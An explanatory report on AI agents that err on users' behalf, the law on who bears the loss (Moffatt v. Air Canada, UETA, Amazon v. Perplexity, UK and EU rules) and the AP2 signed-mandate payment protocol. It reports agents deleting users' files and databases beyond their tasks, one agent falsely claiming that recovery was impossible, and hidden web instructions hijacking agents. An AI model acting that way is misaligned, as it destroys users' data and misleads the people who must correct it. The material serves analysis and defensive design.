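Backups protected both Lemkin and William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. On 4 November 2026, according to Cross, Baude asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from the version history kept by Dropbox, a file storage service, which Claude could not reach. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a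 television production's server wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. If that report is right, the production had no usable copy elsewhere.

A backup restores only what it saved, so a rollback can discard good work done since the last checkpoint, and it cannot recall a sent email. The user also has to know about the backup. SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery of Lemkin's data, and Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the statement. It is safer to look up the recovery options in the documentation or ask the company's support staff, and to try restoring something unimportant before an emergency.

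### How often this happens

Two publicised incidents cannot show how common such deletions are. Lemkin was already posting about his project every day, and his post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views. Yue's story spread partly because her job is to keep AI systems under control. Someone with a small following who loses a folder of photographs may tell nobody, and other losses may go unnoticed.

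Lemkin's agent also ran on Claude models from 2025 that are now outdated. The later cases show that the problem persists with newer models, but not whether it has become rarer per task, because people now give agents far more work.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes the Replit case and points to a similar one involving Google's Gemini, but calculating how often such incidents happen would also require the number of tasks that agents completed. Database entries can also be wrong. In OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written explanation gives the result as "permanent data loss", although the rollback had worked. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*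 (2026), but this figure doesn't show how many users lost data.

News coverage reveals little about how often agents delete users' data. If four million people each gave an agent ten tasks a week, agents would handle 40 million tasks a week. There would be about 2,080 unwanted deletions a year if one task in a million caused one, and about 21 if the rate were one in 100 million. Journalists might write about the same five or six cases at either rate.

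In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents regularly ran commands that could do this kind of damage. It is not known how many of those commands were unwanted. Companies such as Replit are better placed to find out, because they can record how often customers restore a database after an agent has changed it. They could publish that number per million sessions, although it would miss customers who believed an agent's claim that recovery was impossible.

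## Who is responsible under the law when an agent errs

Replit's chief executive chose to offer Lemkin a refund, but Yue had no company to ask for one. A user's right to compensation depends heavily on whose system made the mistake. A Canadian tribunal readily held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. A customer whose own agent errs is in a much weaker position, with hardly any case law to rely on.

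### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

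In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also held that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the policy page, because a customer has no reason to know which part of a website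 is accurate.

Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He appears to have made two mistakes in adding up the fares. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. He also put the reduced price of the first flight at $474.23, although the amounts he listed for it add up to $464.23. Moffatt should have received $20 more.

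The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In a message to other academics, Steve Hedley, a legal scholar in Ireland, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer misled by a generated screen that nobody saved would find it much harder to prove what the screen showed.

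The principle still seems sound, and it fits the hotel card whose "Hold room" button booked a room. The hotel chose to let an agent deal with its customers and, unlike the traveller, can test that agent, correct it or switch it off.

### A ticket to the wrong Portland

Suppose a traveller in Chicago asks their own agent for a flight to Portland, Maine, on 12 June. The agent confuses it with Portland, Oregon, clicks through the airline's review page and pays $380 for a non-refundable ticket. Moffatt's argument does not work here because the airline misled nobody. Its review page showed that the ticket was to Oregon.

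In the United States, the main state law on such purchases is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing what it does. The definition covers both the airline's booking system and the traveller's agent.

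Under section 14, as worded in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The traveller therefore can't escape the purchase just because no person saw it. But section 14 removes only that objection. According to an explanation of UETA published by the Alaska Legislature, the act is not a general contracting statute and leaves the ordinary rules of contract as they were.

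Section 9 attributes the purchase to the traveller. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and under the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent.

Section 10 seems more relevant because it deals with errors. The version in the New Hampshire General Court's *Effect of Change or Error* applies, like the model law, to automated transactions that involve an individual. An individual can cancel the effect of an error they made when dealing with another party's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. When they learn of the error, they must not have used or benefited from what they received, and they must promptly tell the other party and follow reasonable instructions for returning it. The parties cannot remove this right by contract.

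The drafters were thinking of someone who types 100 instead of 10 on an order form. They wanted sellers to add a confirmation screen, and a seller who does so is largely safe from section 10. The outcome for the traveller depends on small differences in what happened:

| What happened | Does section 10 help the traveller? |
|---|---|
| They type the wrong date on the airline's site, which takes payment at once | Yes, if they report it promptly and don't use the ticket |
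| They make the same slip, but the site shows a review page first | No, because they had a chance to correct it |
| Their agent picks Oregon and clicks through a review page | Almost certainly not |
| Their agent picks Oregon on a site with no review page | Unclear, because the agent made the error |

Under section 10, it matters only whether the airline's system offered a chance to correct the error, and in the third case it did. The traveller might object that no human had that chance because no human saw the page, but the traveller had chosen to send an agent to deal with the system.

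### A tool or a representative

The outcome in the last row of the table depends on how a court views electronic agents. The drafters' comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, and people are generally responsible for the results of using a tool. This rule can count against the traveller, but it could also help them. If the agent's clicks count as the traveller's own acts, its errors should arguably count as the traveller's own errors, and section 10 would then apply to a site with no review page. An airline would answer that the law mentions individuals and electronic agents separately, so an error "made by the individual" cannot mean one made by software. The airline's argument fits the wording better, but the traveller's fits the section's purpose, which was to encourage sellers to offer a chance to correct mistakes.

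Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued instead, in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, that the law should treat such programs much like human representatives, because agency law already has a principled way to decide which contracts should bind the person represented. A human representative who acts within their authority binds that person. The traveller authorised a ticket to Maine, so the agent exceeded its actual authority. But a representative can also have apparent authority, which exists when the other side reasonably believes, because of something the person represented did, that the representative may act. The traveller probably created that belief by giving the agent an airline login and a saved card.

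The tool and agency approaches would usually give the same answer for one ordinary ticket. They could differ if the agent bought forty tickets for a person who had only ever bought one at a time, because the airline might have reason to doubt the agent's authority. The agency approach would also raise the question of whom a traveller can sue when the agent ignores instructions, which the tool approach avoids. A traveller can sue a human travel agent, but software has no money and owes no duties, so the claim would have to be against the company that provides it.

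UETA's drafters wrote in 1999 that electronic agents might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

If section 10 does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. In most American states, when only one party was mistaken about something basic, that party can get out of the contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline that sells a $380 ticket to Oregon, for example, has no reason to suspect a mistake.

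### Who pays for the ticket

By default, then, the traveller bears the cost of the agent's mistake. The best remedy may be the ordinary rules on airline bookings. US rules generally require airlines to let customers cancel without penalty within 24 hours, or to hold a fare for that long, if they book at least a week before departure. A traveller can probably get the money back if they read the agent's report the same evening, but probably not if they read it two days later.

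The airline would bear the loss if it had caused the error, for example with a page that hid the state or preselected the wrong airport. In the experiments on deceptive websites, both people and agents often fell for preselected options. A traveller with this complaint would do better under consumer protection law than under section 10, but would need a record of the page the agent saw.

The card issuer is unlikely to cover an agent's mistaken purchase. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The limit therefore protects people whose cards are stolen, but probably not a cardholder who gave the agent the card and asked it to buy a flight.

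That leaves the agent's provider, which made the system that confused the two cities. The traveller could sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. They could also sue for breach of contract, but the provider's terms would then apply. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, which predate its Dots agents, capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also made users responsible for checking the accuracy of output. Under that cap, a customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $380, and someone on a free plan at most $100. A court might refuse to enforce such a cap, but few people would sue over a $380 loss.

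There is a good economic argument for making providers pay more. If an agent makes one wrong $380 purchase in every 10,000, refunding the wrong ones would cost an average of 3.8 cents per purchase. The provider could easily add that to its price, and paying the refunds would give it a financial reason to reduce the error rate. Without a refund, a single traveller loses the whole $380 at once and can do little about the error rate.

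The main objection to this is that customers who had merely changed their minds would also file claims. If false claims outnumbered true ones ten to one and the provider paid them all, the cost would rise to about 42 cents. Users might also give vaguer instructions if someone else paid for misunderstandings. Providers would therefore want proof of what the user had asked for. Providing that proof is one use of mandates, the digitally signed records that payment companies are developing for agents.

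If the traveller had approved a prompt reading "Chicago to Portland, 12 June, $380", the provider would argue that the mistake was the traveller's. Legally that is a strong argument, although the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that a click is often poor proof that anyone read the prompt. Approval of a prompt that leaves out the state should also count for less than approval of one that includes it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that how often an agent pauses for approval is a design choice, which may fall to the developer, the company deploying the agent or the user. It seems fair that whoever decides to let an agent buy things without asking should bear more of the cost when it buys the wrong one.

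### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known American lawsuit about shopping agents is over whether a shop can keep a customer's agent out, not who is responsible when an agent errs. But in that case an appeal court has had to consider who is acting when an agent clicks.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do next. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it did not allow this. Perplexity decided not to name the Assistant in the text that a browser sends to identify itself. Naming it there would have let Amazon block it.

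Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. In her view, Perplexity was probably entering customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August 2026. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for the court, reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so the question was whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon,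 with the Assistant's help.

Earlier cases did not settle the matter. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook. A 2022 case involved a browser extension that passively collected data users received anyway, whereas the Assistant moves around the site. Smith relied partly on the principle that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. He also noted that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers accomplices to a crime for using a shopping assistant.

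This result is reassuring for users, but it doesn't help the traveller much, because treating the agent's actions as the user's own helps answer an accusation of hacking but makes it harder to say "I didn't buy this". Still, entering a computer and agreeing to a contract are separate legal matters, and Smith limited the ruling. He wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. A traveller who sued an agent's provider could cite that sentence.

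Amazon had also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and that this would damage its relationship with customers. Smith found the threat too abstract to justify the ban. He did not consider whether a customer who overpaid because of the Assistant could recover the difference from Perplexity.

According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision may give AI developers some protection. That protection is provisional because the appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the district court. On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

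Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove this, the earlier ruling may lose much of its force, because Smith expressly left open what the court would decide on different facts.

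In the same few days, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told shoppers that access by an unauthorised agent breaks its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". According to Constantin, Amazon also complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

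The wording of that message matters to users because it refers to the customer's contract, not Meta's. Smith had noted that Amazon could still use its terms of service to regulate how its customers get access. A person who sends an agent to a shop that forbids agents may therefore be the one breaking an agreement, probably without having read it. The shop could refuse to serve the agent, as Amazon did, and might conceivably close the customer's account.

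### British regulators

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has taken the same position that Rivers took in Canada. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

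In one of the CMA's examples, which closely resembles Moffatt's case, a customer service agent keeps giving people wrong information about their cancellation rights, and the business must correct this quickly. In another, a service uses an agent to find people the cheapest deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and whether it has links with suppliers. A company that offers a personal shopping agent would be wise to do the same, since its agent also chooses among sellers for a customer who never sees the alternatives.

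The CMA also tells businesses to have a person "actively checking" that an agent makes correct decisions, and someone with suitable experience regularly reviewing its exchanges with customers. The programming experiment showed that people who check actively can still miss most silent defects, so a company could follow this guidance and still give many customers wrong answers. Because it would remain responsible for those answers, it has good reason to also test the agent on cases with known answers.

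A traveller is a customer of the company that provides their agent, so a claim against that company also concerns a business's duties to its customers. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it cannot exclude that duty in its terms. A British traveller therefore has a better argument against the provider than an American one who faces a $100 cap. The British traveller would still have to show that confusing the two Portlands was careless, and the provider might reply that even a carefully built agent sometimes errs.

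The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published the same day, is less definite about personal agents than the guidance is about business agents. It warns that people may rely on agents too readily and become less able to intervene, and that opaque decisions make it harder to challenge an unfair outcome or seek redress. It also leaves open whether current consumer protections are adequate.

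Other British regulators share these doubts. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings the CMA together with the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications. In April 2026 it said that agents were making liability, consent and user control less clear, and that existing oversight was not keeping up with the challenges, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Businesses had asked the forum for rules that depend on how autonomous an agent is. The web page for the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* summarises a joint statement that the four regulators issued on 30 October about how existing law applies to personal agents. The regulators also promised to keep working with the government as more people use such agents.

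### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets more specific duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the systems work. A company that uses such a system must normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. People could use these logs to check an agent's own report of what it did.

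Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laws rarely name this bias, but awareness alone may not do much to reduce it.

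Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or decides on access to public benefits, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that screens applications for an employer would normally qualify, while one that books flights or organizes an inbox would not. The Act's duties for companies that use AI also do not apply to people who use it for personal purposes.

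Under the original timetable, the two articles were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay would matter to employers and banks, but it would hardly affect the traveller, whose agent is outside the high-risk category whichever date applies.

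Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, may do more for some users. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. This includes the destruction of data, unless the owner uses the data for professional purposes. A European whose commercial agent wiped their family photographs could therefore have a claim, but a company that lost its customer database could not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, which might rule out a claim over an agent like Yue's. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the traveller would still have to pay for the ticket to Oregon.

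## The Agent Payments Protocol and proof of what the user agreed to

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025, is a set of rules for producing proof of what a user agreed to. The user approves a signed mandate that sets out what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the order check the purchase against it before any money moves. With such a mandate, the traveller who paid for a ticket to Oregon would have a stronger argument that they had asked for one to Maine.

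### What a shop cannot tell

Existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a website they trust, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. When an agent places the order, the shop can't tell whether the customer asked for the item, the agent misunderstood, or a hostile web page tricked the agent with hidden instructions. The card number shows only that the agent had access to the card.

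In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) calls this the key question for shops. Birch also cites Meta's statement that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that the purchases averaged more than $200.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent. It therefore treats every language model as a possible attacker, including the user's own agent, and requires ordinary program code to do all the checking. A mandate, like read-only access to an inbox, is meant to work even if the agent ignores its user's instructions.

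### Two mandates and who signs them

A digital signature is a code that software calculates from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed that exact document, because changing even one character makes the check fail.

PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the three mandates AP2 originally had, for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. The current version, 0.2, has two. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card. It goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the credential provider (the digital wallet or other service that holds the user's card details).

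Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed one authorises a specific purchase.

| Record | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's offer, with items and prices | Shop | Shop |
| Open mandates, with the user's limits | Not needed | User, or the agent's provider for them |
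| Closed mandates, for one purchase | User, or the agent's provider for them | Agent |
| Receipts | Shop and its payment processor | Shop and its payment processor |

In a dispute, it matters whether the user or the agent's provider signed the record of what the user agreed to. In one of AP2's two models, the user has a digital credential, and their device signs with its key. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user taps "approve", so the signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent. That may satisfy a shop, but it is weaker evidence when the user's complaint is against that company.

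### The purchase, step by step

When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs it, which commits the shop to the items and price. The agent then writes the contents of both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", the screen where the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.

Next, the agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token for that purchase. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current cart before taking the payment. Both mandates contain a hash, a short fingerprint of the shop's signed offer, so a thief cannot attach the payment to a different cart. UCP, Google's wider shopping protocol, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's full offer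 and signature, so neither side can easily claim later that the terms were different.

This resembles an ordinary online checkout, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that one can often be used instead. Mandates add more when the user is absent. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale.

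In that case, the user approves open mandates and leaves. These mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief cannot use them without the agent's secret key. They should also expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation's example, a purchase of $199 trainers with a $200 limit, the mandates last an hour.

Once the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the items, and the credential provider checks the amount. A company that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat that limit as violated. A shop that is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to come back and approve the cart personally.

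### Who supports it, and what the card networks are building

More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group's work on payments, and AP2 is one starting point for specifications the group is still developing. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* points out that the donation also helps keep Google deeply involved in the field.

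Support for AP2 does not mean that many purchases already use mandates. The protocol's sample agents run with simulated payment companies, and its documentation still describes fully delegated shopping as part of "the near future".

The card networks' own schemes record different things. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how companies create and share a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent defines how a bank, network or shop can verify it afterwards. Verifiable Intent is compatible with AP2 but also works without it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps a shop recognise an approved agent from signatures on the agent's web requests, so it provides more information about which agent is visiting than about what its user wanted.

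EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. Its proposed "Intent Services" would let companies register a user's instruction and retrieve it before, during or after a payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). With AP2, by contrast, the agent itself presents the signed instruction.

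Companies are trying to connect these schemes. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that about two dozen firms joined the stablecoin company Rain in August to standardise authorisation and risk management. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) described a similar effort by those three companies. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single standard will win and advises shops not to wait for one.

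Having several schemes is a nuisance for shops and could also confuse users. Kaushik warns that protocols may come to represent consent and its limits differently. If "at most $200" includes booking fees in one scheme but not in another, a user could give the same instruction twice and get different protection.

### Two concert tickets for at most $200

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy "two concert tickets, at most $200 in all". The agent writes an open checkout mandate that names the ticket shop, lists the acceptable tickets by their product IDs, and sets the quantity to two. It also writes an open payment mandate with a maximum of $200. The user approves both and goes to work.

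| What the agent puts in the cart | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard tickets at $95, plus $18 in fees each | $226 | Refused, because the payment is over the limit |
| Two standard tickets at $80, plus $18 in fees each | $196 | Passes |
| The same two tickets and a $3 programme | $199 | Refused, because the programme is not on the list |
| Two restricted-view tickets, fees included | $190 | Passes, if their ID is on the list |

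AP2 is most useful in cases like the first refusal. An agent that looked only at the ticket prices would see $190 and think the order was within the $200 limit, but AP2 applies the limit to the final payment of $226, which includes fees. People and agents in the experiments on deceptive websites rarely uncovered hidden fees, but a program that compares the total with the limit would still reject the payment. The third cart shows that AP2 can also stop a shop from adding an item the user didn't request, although an extra disguised as a fee might pass if the total stayed under $200.

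The restricted-view tickets pass because the user never excluded them. An agent trying to make the purchase succeed might list every kind of ticket for the concert, or the shop might sell all its seats under one ID. The limit can even steer the agent towards worse seats, because after the refusal at $226 it would look for something cheaper, such as a seat behind a pillar.

Nobody has broken a rule here, and every signature is valid. The mandate proves that the user approved, in writing, two tickets for no more than $200, but not that the user would be happy with seats behind a pillar.

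More careful wording helps only if software can check it. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. AP2 has a ready-made limit for the price but none for the distance from the stage. The agent would have to turn "close" into a list of ticket IDs before the sale, when the shop may not have published any IDs. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a shop that hasn't added support for them has to refuse the purchase or ask the user.

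In the Portland case, the result would depend on when the agent made its mistake. If the mandate listed flights to Portland, Maine, and the agent later chose Oregon, the airline's software would refuse the order. But if the agent confused the cities while writing the mandate, the traveller would approve a flight to Oregon, and the signed record would support the airline's case. AP2 provides evidence for such disputes, but the law and the card networks determine who pays. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the mandates, so users would be wise to keep copies.

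### Who draws the confirmation screen

A security principle from the 1990s called "what you see is what you sign" requires a trustworthy program to display the same information that a person is about to sign. A person cannot read the raw data that a device signs, so faulty or hostile software could otherwise display a payment of $50 and have the device sign one for $5,000. The signature would be genuine, but the person would never have agreed to that amount. European payment rules include a related requirement called dynamic linking, which ties a customer's approval to a specific amount and recipient.

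AP2 applies the principle through the trusted surface, which must be "non-agentic", meaning that ordinary code has to run it and no language model may do any of its work. It could be part of a bank's app, a phone's operating system or a browser, or a fixed part of the shopping app. It has to display the mandate's contents, obtain the user's consent and create the signed mandate. If the agent's provider signs for the user, the provider must ensure that the agent cannot reach the signing key or use it without going through the trusted surface.

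These are good rules, and they exclude a generated interface for the final approval. But the agent still writes the mandate that the screen displays. If the user asked for Saturday and the agent wrote Sunday, a screen that displays the mandate accurately will show Sunday, and the user has to notice the error. Since people often approve such prompts out of habit, they can easily approve the agent's error.

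What the screen shows can also differ from the mandate. Each acceptable item has an ID and a title, such as "Floor seat", but AP2 matches purchases by the ID alone. If the agent pairs the title "Floor seat" with the ID of a restricted-view ticket, the user could approve a floor seat and get the restricted-view ticket. The hotel card's "Hold room" button had the same weakness. The trusted surface could prevent this mismatch by getting the title from the shop's catalogue instead of from the agent.

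In one sample request, for a $150 pet rabbit, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates to be signed as separate objects. The text and the mandates match in the sample, but the documentation does not describe a check that they always do. An application would be safer if it generated the text from the mandates.

Confusion over units could also cause errors. AP2 sets the maximum for a single payment in cents, so $200 is 20000. The total budget for repeated purchases appears to be in dollars, since its example value is 1000.00. A developer who entered 20000 there, meaning $200, would let the agent spend $20,000. A screen that reads "up to $20,000" would give the user a chance to catch the mistake, but one that repeats the agent's summary, "up to $200", would hide it.

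### When the facts change after approval

Even a correct approval can go out of date. AP2 partly addresses this by making the shop compare the closed mandate with the latest version of the cart, so a price change would stop the purchase. The comparison would not catch a change that isn't recorded in the cart, such as a concert moving to another hall.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such changes. In one task, the agent had to use email, a calendar and a booking website to arrange a clinic appointment. After the agent had seen the session's location, the software changed it without announcement. The agent could see the new location by returning to the original page.

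| What the final review step showed | Correct bookings by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the page | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

The reminder made almost no difference, although the correct information was one click away. Showing the location itself made a large difference, and the gain over the reminder remained statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper.

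The second task was to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed. The right payment was either the claim minus the deductible or the current limit, whichever was smaller. If someone claims $1,200 with a $200 deductible and the limit has just dropped from $900 to $800, the agent should approve $800. Opus 5 checked the policy again without help and got all 10 cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right without a refreshed review step and 9 of 10 with one, but this gain was not significant after the same correction. How much a refreshed screen helps therefore depends on the model and the task.

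Kadu and colleagues tested agents, so their result is directly relevant to purchases made in the user's absence, when only the agent can review the order. A ticket shop could use it by including the current date, hall and seat type in the final offer, so that the agent sees them just before it signs. The experiment does not show how well a person would use a refreshed confirmation screen.

### Privacy, fatigue and vague limits

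Companies could learn a lot about a shopper from mandates. A shop that knew a customer would pay up to $200 might raise a $150 price to $199. To limit this, AP2 uses selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that a company needs to check the purchase. If a user would accept red or blue shoes and the agent picks red, the shop doesn't need to learn that blue was also acceptable. The spending limit is in the payment mandate, and nobody checks it until the shop has signed its price.

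This protects the current purchase better than later ones. A shop that acts as its own payment processor, which AP2 allows, could see the limit and remember it. The documentation also acknowledges that companies could share mandates under separate agreements, which AP2 doesn't govern.

Approval fatigue is harder to solve. Signing a mandate for every purchase means more prompts for the user, but signing a few broad mandates gives the agent more freedom. The designers recommend short expiry times, notifications about purchases made in the user's absence, and a place to manage active mandates. Notifications arrive after the agent has paid, so they mostly help with purchases the user can still cancel. Many people may prefer not to delegate payment at all. In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

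For vague mandates, the protocol relies partly on the agent restating its interpretation of the request, which the user must confirm before leaving. A user who reads the message carefully would catch a wrong city or date, but not the restricted-view tickets unless the agent mentioned them. A more useful message would describe the worst purchase that the mandate allows, such as "two seats, possibly with a restricted view, for up to $200 including fees".

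The designers also reply that the limits cap the damage even when the agent chooses badly. This helps substantially, because an agent with a saved card and no mandate could spend up to the card's limit. But the cap holds only if the agent cannot use the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids reuse unless the agent has received a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Credential providers and card networks may reject a second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If none does, a hijacked agent could place two $200 orders under a $200 limit.
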